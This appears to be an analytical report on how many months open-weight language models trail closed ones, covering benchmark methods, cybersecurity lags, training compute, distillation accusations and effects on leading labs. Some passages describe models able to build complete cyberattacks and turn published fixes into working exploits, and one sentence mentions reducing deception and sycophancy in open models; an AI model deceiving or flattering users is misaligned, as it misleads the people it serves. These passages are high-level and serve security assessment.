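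Private testing can also put open models at a disadvantage. Testers don't want to send secret questions to a Chinese developer, so they often run its model through another host that promises not to keep the data. If that host has set the model up badly, which can be hard to detect, the score falls and the lag looks longer. Some closed developers may also have had an advantage, since OpenAI had access to FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, and the owners of the ARC puzzles send them to closed models over the internet.

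The scores vary in quality. Only six of the 17 benchmarks have scores from a single independent group that ran every model in a comparable way. But the lag changed similarly over time on the public and private tests, so leaked questions are less likely to explain its growth since January 2025.

### Which gaps count, and on what date?

The 17-benchmark analysis also measures lag differently from Raschka, and its method tends to give longer lags. For most tests, the researchers set thresholds 5 percentage points apart and measure the time from when a closed model first crosses each one to when an open model does. Raschka looks only at the open model's final score.

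Suppose closed models pass 50% in January, 55% in March and 60% in May, and an open model then jumps from 45% to 60% in July. The threshold method records lags of six, four and two months, an average of four, while Raschka's method gives two months. The threshold method measures how long each gap lasted, and Raschka's measures the age of the closed model that the new open model has matched. For the same reason, one data point for Kimi K2.5 showed a lag of about 10 months, although the researchers did not think the model as a whole was that far behind.

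Few benchmarks include every important model, so someone has to judge whether the first recorded model to cross a threshold was actually the first. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgements and sometimes overruled it, always to accept more data. Luck also affects the estimates, because the first model to cross a threshold often had an unusually good run. Testers usually try more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances at a lucky run and can lengthen the estimated lag.

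A lag can also be assigned to either of two dates. R1, for example, crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after o1-preview. That lag could be assigned to September 2024, when o1-preview came out, to measure how long open models would take to match the best closed model of the day, or to January 2025, to measure how long before then a closed model had reached the level that open models had just matched.

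The researchers used the second, backward-looking version because the forward-looking one underestimates the lag for recent months. It can include only thresholds that open models have already crossed, so it leaves out the slowest cases. On 3 December 2026, for example, no open model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's score on the Progress Index, so the lag for that score was still unknown.

### Differences between kinds of work

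Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months in general, but by six to seven months in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of the ECI built from security tests. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model, scored 160, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. The leading closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

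AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months differs from Barry's partly because AISI counted from each open model's release, while Barry counted back from mid-October. Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so counting from its release would shorten Barry's lag by about a month. The figures therefore don't show that open models fell further behind between June and October.

AISI did find a change over time in its own tests. Open models released between January and September 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. The newer estimate rests on two models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and two kinds of test:

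- **Short tasks.** Each model had five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind and V4-Pro about five.
- **Simulated networks.** In the main one, an attacker has to complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 was just under seven months behind. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading model for hacking.

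AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It is also unclear whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimated open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 lagged by four months in cybersecurity and six months overall, so open models are not always especially weak at cybersecurity. CAISI still rated GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models at hacking.

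The comparison also depends on how a test limits computing. AISI allowed every model the same number of tokens, but tokens from open models are cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a long run cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, a user could have run V4-Pro about 70 times. A test with equal spending might therefore show a shorter lag, although extra attempts wouldn't help with a step that V4-Pro can never solve.

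Open models are also well behind on some visual tasks. Epoch AI tested models' understanding of IKEA furniture assembly with 60 photographs from three builds. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind.

For long tasks, Mozilla used data from METR, a research organisation that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a person. Mozilla calculated a lag of 4.4 months and a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. Together these give the ratio between the task lengths that closed and open models can manage:

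$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

If the best closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the best open model can handle tasks of about seven hours. Mozilla also estimated that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months. If open and closed models both kept improving at their estimated rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla's calculation is simplified, and small errors in the rates would change that date a great deal.

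The gap varies widely by task in Mozilla's other comparisons, most of which were run by the models' developers. Kimi K3 led a public vote on building websites. On expert office work, Fable 5 was 92 points ahead of K3, equivalent to winning about 63% of direct comparisons. When models had to find several facts in a text of a million tokens, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and V4-Pro 41%.

### The forecast for 3 December 2026

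*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) shows how much a trend can depend on the choice of index. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, measured open models' lag on the Intelligence Index and fitted a straight line to it. The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026.

He did not rely on this forecast because he had repeated the calculation for 18 benchmarks from the same testing company, and their average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. Open models had gone from 15 months behind on the coding index to one or two, while the lag grew moderately on most of the other benchmarks. A fall of about 13 months on one benchmark is enough to offset a rise of 0.8 months on each of the other 17.

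Dborin's forecast for 3 December was wrong on either index. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date, but on the Progress Index, which doesn't test the forecast directly because Dborin had used the Intelligence Index. EconoTimes reported the next day that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index.

K3.1 Pro had looked much better six weeks earlier, when Moonshot began selling access to it. Only Opus 5.5 scored higher on the Intelligence Index, and Willison noted that K3.1 Pro was ahead of three other leading closed models, including Fable 5.1, which it beat by 2 points. On the Progress Index, K3.1 Pro only tied with Fable 5.1. The Intelligence Index would therefore probably have shown a shorter lag than the Progress Index at the time, even though the same company publishes both.

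The Intelligence Index also changes. Mozilla used version 4.1.1 in September, while Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists version 4.3.2, which combines ten tests. Comparing scores from different dates can mix changes in the models with changes in the tests, so Raschka used the Progress Index instead. But a fixed set of tests eventually stops distinguishing between the best models, so Cloutier and colleagues chose new tests for each period.

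### Why a score gap can shrink without any catching up

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that two developers' percentage scores can converge even when one keeps increasing its lead in computing power, because the scores can't go above 100.

They compare a leader that spends more on training every year with a follower that spends a constant amount. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, so the effective computing behind their models grows by a factor of *b* per year for the leader and a smaller factor *a* for the follower. Both start at *C*₀, and *P* is the score a model gets from a given amount of effective computing. The scores converge if

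$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0$$

Two developers' scores eventually converge on any measure that has a ceiling and doesn't fall as computing increases, because both get close to the highest score they can reach. Scores without a ceiling converge only if they grow extremely slowly, roughly more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing.

The lag can keep growing while the scores converge. Suppose the leader and the follower start with equal effective computing, and the leader's quadruples every year while the follower's doubles. After four years, the follower has 16 times as much as it started with. The leader had that much after two years, so the follower is two years behind. After eight years, it is four years behind.

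The table shows the effect of a constant lag instead. The leader can always handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the follower can, as in Mozilla's estimate. For simplicity, the table assumes that a model's odds of completing a one-hour task equal the task length it can handle, in hours.

| Leader's task length | Follower's task length | Leader's score on one-hour tasks | Follower's score | Score gap |
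|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| 1 hour | 34 minutes | 50% | 36% | 14 points |
| 12 hours | 6.9 hours | 92% | 87% | 5 points |
| 100 hours | 57 hours | 99% | 98% | 1 point |

The score gap widens and then almost disappears, although the follower's time lag never shrinks. Measured in hours, the follower's disadvantage grows from under three minutes to more than 40 hours. Fogelson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied their model to METR's data, though they describe the result as stylised and not a forecast.

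Which measure is better depends on what the user needs. A rise in accuracy from 98% to 99% matters little to a programmer who checks an agent's work every hour, but it matters a great deal to one who wants to leave the agent alone for as long as possible. If a task consists of independent steps, an agent that completes each step with 99% reliability has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, while one with 99.5% reliability has an even chance of finishing 138.

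A lag in months is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because changing the scale doesn't change the date when a model first reached a given level. But when scores bunch together near the maximum, the differences between models can be smaller than the measurement error. Counting near-ties as matches will then date the catch-up too early. Scales based on odds have no maximum score. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. But these scales still require tests hard enough to tell the best models apart.

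### Models that closed laboratories hold back

Public comparisons can't include models that nobody outside the developer has tested. Raschka notes that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Epoch AI, for example, lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system for mathematicians in its database but has no ECI score for it.

The effect of release delays on the measured lag depends on how long both closed and open developers hold their finished models. If closed developers wait four months and open developers wait one, a three-month lag between public releases means that open developers finished their model six months later. Open developers also hold models back. For example, Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for 12 days before publishing the weights, and must have had the model for longer than that.

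Estimates of the gap can differ depending on whether they include models available only to selected users. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, explain that Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because the model could build complete, sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic gave it to trusted defenders so that they could find weaknesses first. Epoch's cybersecurity index includes Mythos Preview, with a score of 165, and GLM-5.3 still hadn't matched it by October. An index limited to publicly available models would leave Mythos Preview out.

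In September, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 was also strong at building complete attacks. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Epoch AI also found that the model could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks. An open model can therefore gain a particular dangerous ability before it matches the closed model's overall score.

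### Choosing an estimate

A company choosing a model needs current scores on its own kind of work for models at a price it is willing to pay, preferably from tests whose questions the developers have never seen. A lag measured in months is of little use for that choice.

Security planners need to measure the gap forward, from the first closed model with a dangerous ability to the first open model with the same ability. AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months is a reasonable guide, but its tests ended before open models could reach Mythos Preview's level. Planners should also count from when a restricted model first appears, because counting from its public release would make the warning time look shorter than it was.

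The best way to judge whether open models are catching up is to follow the lag at release on one scale, such as the Progress Index or the ECI, and check the trend against private tests. The drop in AISI's estimate from 6–10 months to 4–7 months is informative because AISI made both estimates. Epoch's estimates of four months for general ability and 6–7 months for cybersecurity come from different tests and counting methods, so they don't form a trend.

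The private tests suggest that an estimate of three or four months may be too low, although their own figure of 8 to 10 months probably partly reflects poor hosting and the threshold method. None of these estimates measures how far apart the laboratories are in their unreleased work.

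## How much of the catching up comes from open releases?

Open-weight models have been roughly three to six months behind closed ones since early 2025, but this doesn't show that open releases kept them so close. Open-weight developers reuse open work, but they also train on closed models' answers, read published papers, hire experienced staff, buy chips and invent methods of their own. Training has also become cheaper for everyone.

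Most of the leading open developers are Chinese, so much of the evidence compares China with the United States instead of open models with closed ones. These comparisons only partly overlap. For example, Alibaba keeps some of its best models closed, and OpenAI and Amazon have released open weights.

### Similar scores with less computing

Epoch AI estimates how many arithmetic operations developers used to train their models. The table lists some of these estimates in units of 10²⁴ operations, with scores from the May 2026 version of the ECI.

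| Model | Access | Released | Training operations (10²⁴) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Closed | March 2023 | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | February 2025 | 33 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | July 2025 | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| Qwen3-235B, July version | Open weights | July 2025 | 4.8 | 146 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights | August 2025 | 4.9 | 141 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | August 2025 | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
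| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open weights | December 2025 | 4.2 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open weights | January 2026 | 5.8 | 148 |

If these figures are right, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about one-eleventh of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out less than six months later and scored 2 points lower, which is within the margin of error. Epoch gives no estimate of training compute for newer closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

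More efficient training explains part of this. K2.5 scored 22 points more than the original GPT-4 with about a quarter of the computing. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (a 2.8-fold fall per year). But in the 173 days between GPT-5 and K2.5, that rate would reduce the computing by a factor of about 1.6, not 11. Greater efficiency also helps the leaders, so it can't by itself explain why followers stay close.

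A simple calculation shows how long a lag to expect from a shortage of computing alone. Suppose leaders and followers always have equally good methods, but followers train with 1/*k* as much computing. If the leaders' effective computing (computing multiplied by efficiency) grows by a factor of *g* per year, followers reach the leaders' current level after

$$L = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

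By Epoch's figures, training computing grew only 1.6-fold per year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though Epoch has estimated four- to fivefold growth for leading models in general. Multiplying these rates by 2.8 gives a *g* of about 4.5 to 12.6. For *k* = 11, the expected lag is then 12 to 19 months. The measured lag is three to six months, so followers are at least half a year closer than the calculation predicts. This result depends heavily on the speculative figure for GPT-5. If that figure is three times too high, the expected lag is only 6 to 11 months, which may be little more than the measured lag.

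The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much shared methods help followers catch up, because it assumes that followers get them immediately. If secrecy kept followers a year behind in efficiency, the expected lag would be five to eight months longer.

Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) also expresses surprise that closed laboratories' lead did not grow as their advantage in computing would suggest. According to Just Security, a US law and policy site, a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 found that the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing and China 14%.

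The table gives little sign that closed laboratories have secret methods that make their training more efficient. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with almost the same amount of computing as Alibaba used for Qwen3-235B, and OpenAI's model scored 5 points lower. This is weak evidence, since the margins of error overlap and OpenAI may not have used its best methods in a model it was giving away.

### Do better methods help small developers as much as large ones?

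Some methods save more computing the larger the model is. Suppose a task takes *C* operations with an old method and *C*^0.9 with a new one. The new method is about 63 times as efficient in a run of 10¹⁸ operations and about 250 times in a run of 10²⁴. If a developer publishes such a method, the richest laboratories gain the most from it.

Ho and colleagues' work implied that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the main improvements on small models and surveyed the literature for others, but could account for a gain of less than 100-fold. They found that most of the rest came from changes whose advantage grows with scale, especially the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use.

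So small developers have gained much less from better algorithms than the usual estimates suggest. The finding matters less for Moonshot and DeepSeek, which train at large scale and have always used transformers. But it makes the 2.8-fold annual rate less certain for them, because that rate is an average over a period that included the switch to transformers.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examined 809 models from 2022 to 2025 in *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance differences at the frontier to the computing power used in training. Below the frontier, both shared progress and companies' private techniques greatly reduced the computing power needed to reach a given score. This fits the idea that followers can use better methods to reach last year's level with less computing power, while leaders advance mainly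 by using more. But efficiency varied more than 40-fold even between models from the same company, so computing power alone is a poor predictor of any one model's performance.

### Papers, people and inventions

Closed developers also help followers by publishing research. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and every laboratory could use it without anyone releasing a model. Even an announcement can help, because knowing that an approach works makes it less risky to spend heavily on it. When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it showed that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, but it did not publish its recipe. DeepSeek matched o1-preview 130 days later, though it was already working on reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much time the announcement saved.

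Staff who change jobs can take unpublished knowledge with them. Zegart and Johnston (2025), at the Hoover Institution, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had some experience in the United States. DeepSeek therefore didn't depend on recruiting large numbers of people from American laboratories. But these figures don't measure how much knowledge moved, because one person who knows which experiments failed could save a new employer months of work.

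Chinese laboratories also invent many methods themselves, including DeepSeek's attention designs and GRPO, and Moonshot's fix for Muon. Z.ai benefits from an open release when it uses one of DeepSeek's inventions, while DeepSeek gains nothing from openness by using its own. The share of catching up that comes from open releases therefore differs between companies, and is probably larger for Z.ai than for DeepSeek.

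### The accusation of 8 September 2026

The most disputed explanation is distillation from closed models. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of the practice. The agencies alleged that the six companies had taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms. They called distillation the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy and said it greatly reduced development time and cost, but gave no figure for either saving.

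Some of the dates in the agencies' allegations don't fit together. The agencies alleged that DeepSeek used American models on a list to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before any of the Claude models on the list came out. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1. But the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025, after the period the agencies described.

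China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to questions. Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called distillation a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and that it threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

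A year earlier, in the supplement to its *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek had said that the web pages it used to train V3's base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not deliberately added such data during pretraining. If so, some distillation can happen by accident, because closed models' answers are common on the web.

### Could Moonshot have distilled Fable 5 into Kimi K3?

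The agencies also alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had made a similar claim in July. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xia, who replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that independent researchers also pointed to the lack of public evidence and to K3's technical innovations.

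Xia's dates understate the time between Fable 5 and K3. Raschka's figures imply that Fable 5 was available by 9 June, about five weeks before K3. That was probably too late for Fable 5 to affect K3's design or most of its pretraining, but it left Moonshot enough time to add some of Fable 5's answers to K3's post-training data. Older Claude models could have contributed over a longer period.

### How much does distillation contribute?

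*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, quotes an unnamed US official as saying that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work told Reuters it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The official also said that in July talks, Chinese regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

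Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found many open descriptions of distillation. In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. These documents show that distillation is common, but the projects are small and don't show how much it helped models such as K3.

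Anthropic has published larger numbers. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, it attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). These are Anthropic's own counts, and the company competes with the developers it accuses.

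Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates from the February figures that Moonshot and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3's set of worked examples had about 20 billion, so this is enough to make a real difference to post-training. At the same length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. But an exchange can include long documents or code that the developer supplied, so much of this text may not have been written by Claude.

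The number of tokens is also a poor measure of benefit, because answers from a stronger model sometimes make the model trained on them worse. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000 of the exchanges in February, which Interconnects considers negligible for a large model. Yet DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released about two months later, had the shortest lag that yaroslavvb found. DeepSeek may have used other closed models more heavily, but its progress does not seem to have depended on Claude.

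The timing also raises doubts about distillation as the main cause. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank, estimates in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the gap between the best American and Chinese scores on the ECI shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. Most of the catching up happened before the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic reported in 2026. Earlier distillation from OpenAI's models could still have contributed, and SCSP acknowledges that benchmark scores alone cannot separate the effects of distillation from Chinese companies' own progress.

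Distillation may also matter less than it used to. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers mainly use other models' answers to get a new model started, and that the largest gains come afterward from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which another model's answers can't replace. The researcher adds that Western companies pay human experts for similar worked solutions, and that Chinese companies could do the same at greater cost. If so, losing access to American models would make post-training more expensive but would not stop it.

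Even informed observers find this hard to judge. On 17 February 2026, Lambert wrote that a large part of open models' catching up probably came from constant distillation from closed ones, though he expected this to matter less as reinforcement learning grew. About a week later, his newsletter's response to Anthropic concluded that distillation was not a crucial factor in Chinese laboratories' post-training. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, however, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think that distillation plausibly has a significant influence and deserves special attention because it may be easier to restrict than other sources of American help.

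None of these people or organisations has estimated how many months of lag, or points of score, distillation accounts for. Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a partial test. The company said in October that they had left distillers with 90% to 99% less data. If the US official is right, Chinese models should soon fall further behind. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months, though tighter chip controls would also contribute. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out in November, but Moonshot could have collected data for it before the safeguards took effect.

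### Can an open teacher replace a closed one?

A small experiment suggests that developers don't always need a closed model to generate training data. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their s1 model on 1,000 solutions from a closed Google model. They later used the open model DeepSeek-R1 to write new solutions to the same questions, and the model trained on these did at least as well.

Developers of open datasets have largely made the same change. Voronoi's *Open models' training data* (2026) examined 27 widely used post-training datasets. American models, mostly OpenAI's, generated 82% of the rows in the 2023 datasets, while Chinese models, mostly DeepSeek's and Alibaba's, generated 98% of the rows in the 2025 datasets. One very large Nvidia dataset dominates the 2025 figure, but the Chinese share is 88% without it. Row counts are a crude measure, because a row can be a short answer or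 a long piece of reasoning.

The change means small developers now rely more on open releases and less directly on closed models. But if DeepSeek or Alibaba trained on closed models' answers, some of what small developers' models learn still comes indirectly from closed models. Open models may also be worse substitutes for closed ones for training models on long agent tasks, where Interconnects judged in February that no other model quite matched Claude.

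### What can developers do with public materials alone?

Fully open models offer the closest thing to a test of this question, because anyone can inspect the materials their developers used. Ai2 released Olmo 3, a fully open model family, in November 2025. The table compares its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with an open-weight model of the same size and a closed model released in the same week.

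| | Olmo 3 Think 32B | Qwen3 32B | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Fully open | Open weights | Closed |
| Released | November 2025 | April 2025 | November 2025 |
| Pretraining tokens | About 6 trillion | 36 trillion | Undisclosed |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.5% | 70.9% | 95.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 58.1% | 67.3% | 91.9% |

Ai2 tested both Olmo 3 and Qwen3, but Google reported Gemini's scores, so small differences between either model and Gemini would mean little. Olmo 3 roughly matched Qwen3 in mathematics after training on a sixth as much text, but it did worse on science questions and on a programming test, where it scored 83.5% and Qwen3 scored 90.2%. Qwen3 was seven months old when Olmo 3 came out, and a newer Qwen model of the same size scored 78.8% on AIME.

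Olmo 3 was much further behind closed models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored about 59% on GPQA in June 2024, 17 months before Olmo 3. OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, scored about 79% on AIME 2025, so Olmo 3 was about 11 months or more behind in mathematics. At the time, leading open-weight models were only three to six months behind closed models.

Money could explain much of the difference. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training Olmo 3 took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a quarter of Epoch's figure for DeepSeek-V3.2 and less than 2% of its figure for GPT-5. Under the lag formula, a developer with so little computing would be 19 to 32 months behind GPT-5's developer, so Olmo 3 did better than its budget would suggest.

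Ai2 has continued to improve the recipe. In December 2025 it released Olmo 3.1, which gained more than five points on AIME after three more weeks of reinforcement learning. Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model from March 2026, combined attention with a mechanism that needs less compute and matched Olmo 3's MMLU accuracy after training on 49% fewer tokens. Olmo Hybrid and the newer Olmicro models are small research models, so they don't indicate how close a fully open model could now come to the frontier.

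Olmo 3 is also an imperfect test of public materials, because closed models' outputs entered its training data in several ways. Its midtraining sources included reasoning written by Google's Gemini and an older Ai2 collection of instructions partly written by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team also followed the filtering method from DataComp-LM, whose classifier was trained partly on GPT-4's answers. All of this data is now public, so anyone can reuse it without paying for a closed model, but it would not exist without closed models.

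The Comma models, trained on openly licensed text, avoided most of this and were about two years behind. They also lacked much useful copyrighted text and had only 7 billion parameters, so their longer lag can't be used to measure the value of closed models' answers.

### Which contributions can be bounded?

Splitting the catching up into percentage shares would be misleading, because the factors behind it depend on one another. Alpaca needed both LLaMA's weights and answers from a closed OpenAI model. Removing either would have prevented the project, so either could be credited with the whole gain. It makes more sense to estimate how much longer the lag would be without each factor.

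The evidence sets rough limits on some explanations. Moonshot and Z.ai pretrained their own base models for Kimi K2 and GLM-5, so other companies' weights did not directly replace that training. If the simple formula is right, shared methods may shorten the lag by five to eight months for each year of delay they prevent. Public materials as a whole were enough for Ai2 to bring Olmo 3 within about 12 to 17 months of the frontier on a modest budget. Larger budgets, private data, private inventions and direct distillation from closed models must together explain the remaining difference of 6 to 14 months between Olmo 3 and the leading open-weight models.

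There is no comparable limit for distillation or staff movement, because developers rarely disclose distillation and staff moves leave few records. A better estimate for distillation would require training two copies of a large model, one on closed models' answers and one on open models' answers, but otherwise the same way. Muennighoff and colleagues' experiment came close with 1,000 examples, but a developer would have to repeat it with far more data, and on agent tasks, to learn much about a model like Kimi K3.

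## Do open releases speed up the leading laboratories or only those behind them?

Public materials have helped Ai2, Z.ai and others catch up. The third test for compounding is whether these materials also helped leaders such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google reach their own results sooner. A direct answer would require knowing when a leading laboratory started using a piece of open work and when it would otherwise have had something as good. The laboratories publish neither date, so the evidence is indirect.

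### How open work reaches the leading laboratories

Closed laboratories use open software such as PyTorch and can adopt published methods such as Muon. But a published method saves a laboratory time only if the laboratory hadn't already found it or an equally good one. OpenAI released o1-preview four months before DeepSeek published R1, so OpenAI probably learned less from R1's recipe than Meta did.

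Leading laboratories also run experiments on open models. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that AI agents working as alignment researchers at Anthropic had reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models. But Anthropic could easily afford to train its own small models, so using open ones probably saved it little time.

Students and independent programmers can learn on open models, and some of them later join leading laboratories. This could speed up those laboratories over several years, but nobody has measured the effect, and Habibi's LLaMA study covers only activity on GitHub.

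### Did DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 bring releases forward?

Competition from open models could also affect the leaders, even if they learn nothing from those models. A week after R1 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". The company launched o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but R1 does not seem to have changed that date, since OpenAI had said in December 2024 that o3-mini would arrive around the end of January.

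Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after Kimi K3 appeared, and that Opus 5 immediately ranked first on the Intelligence Index. Training such a model takes far longer than a few days, so K3 could have affected only the release date. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories hold back finished models to release in response to rivals, but Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this.

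An earlier release advances the frontier because the frontier includes only publicly available models. If a laboratory finishes a model in June and launches it in July instead of September, the public gets that capability two months sooner, but the next model arrives sooner only if the laboratory also speeds up its research. There is no clear evidence that R1 or K3 sped up research at the leading laboratories.

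Taboga also lists open-weight releases by American companies among the responses to R1. OpenAI's gpt-oss fits that timing because it came after R1, but Google published its first Gemma models in February 2024, eleven months before R1. None of these was its developer's best model, so they gave trailing laboratories more to build on but did not advance the frontier.

### The cost of advancing the frontier

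Sceptics who doubt that open work moves the frontier usually point to cost. By 2023, training a new large model took $10 million to $100 million of computing, and forecasts put the figure at $1 billion to $10 billion within years. Most people with the right experience also worked at a few laboratories. Sceptics therefore expected open models to be most useful for building new applications, and almost all frontier advances to come from the leading laboratories.

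That has largely held, although the margin is now small. K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index when Moonshot announced it, and K3.1 Pro ranked second. Moonshot is a large company that was reportedly planning to list its shares at a valuation of about $30 billion, so its success doesn't show that small teams can advance the frontier.

Even if the cost argument is right, the leading laboratories may still gain from open work. Outsiders can try a wide range of ideas on small models, and a leading laboratory can use the successful ones in a much larger training run. Some methods save the most computing at that scale.

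### Do cheap substitutes discourage investment?

Open models could also slow frontier development by making it less profitable. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measured how quickly models lose their share of revenue, using weekly data on 358 model versions sold through OpenRouter between February 2024 and October 2026. Model weights don't wear out, so a model loses share mainly because buyers find better alternatives.

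The study classes a version as frontier if it was among the most capable 10% when it appeared. Counting from its fourth week on sale, the median frontier version lost half of its revenue share within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from other companies took about four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts explained almost none of the loss. The study does not separate the closed and open-weight models among these newer ones, so it can't show how much of the loss open releases caused.

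The study's demand model predicts the rate at which a version loses share:

$$\text{rate of loss} = \theta\,(1-s)\,g$$

Here θ measures how strongly buyers respond to capability, *s* is the version's own share, and *g* is the speed at which the frontier advances. The estimated values give 2.74 × (1 − 0.016) × 1.03, or about 2.8 per year. The rate is logarithmic, so after a year the version keeps *e*^−2.8, or 6%, of its share, close to the 4% the researchers measured.

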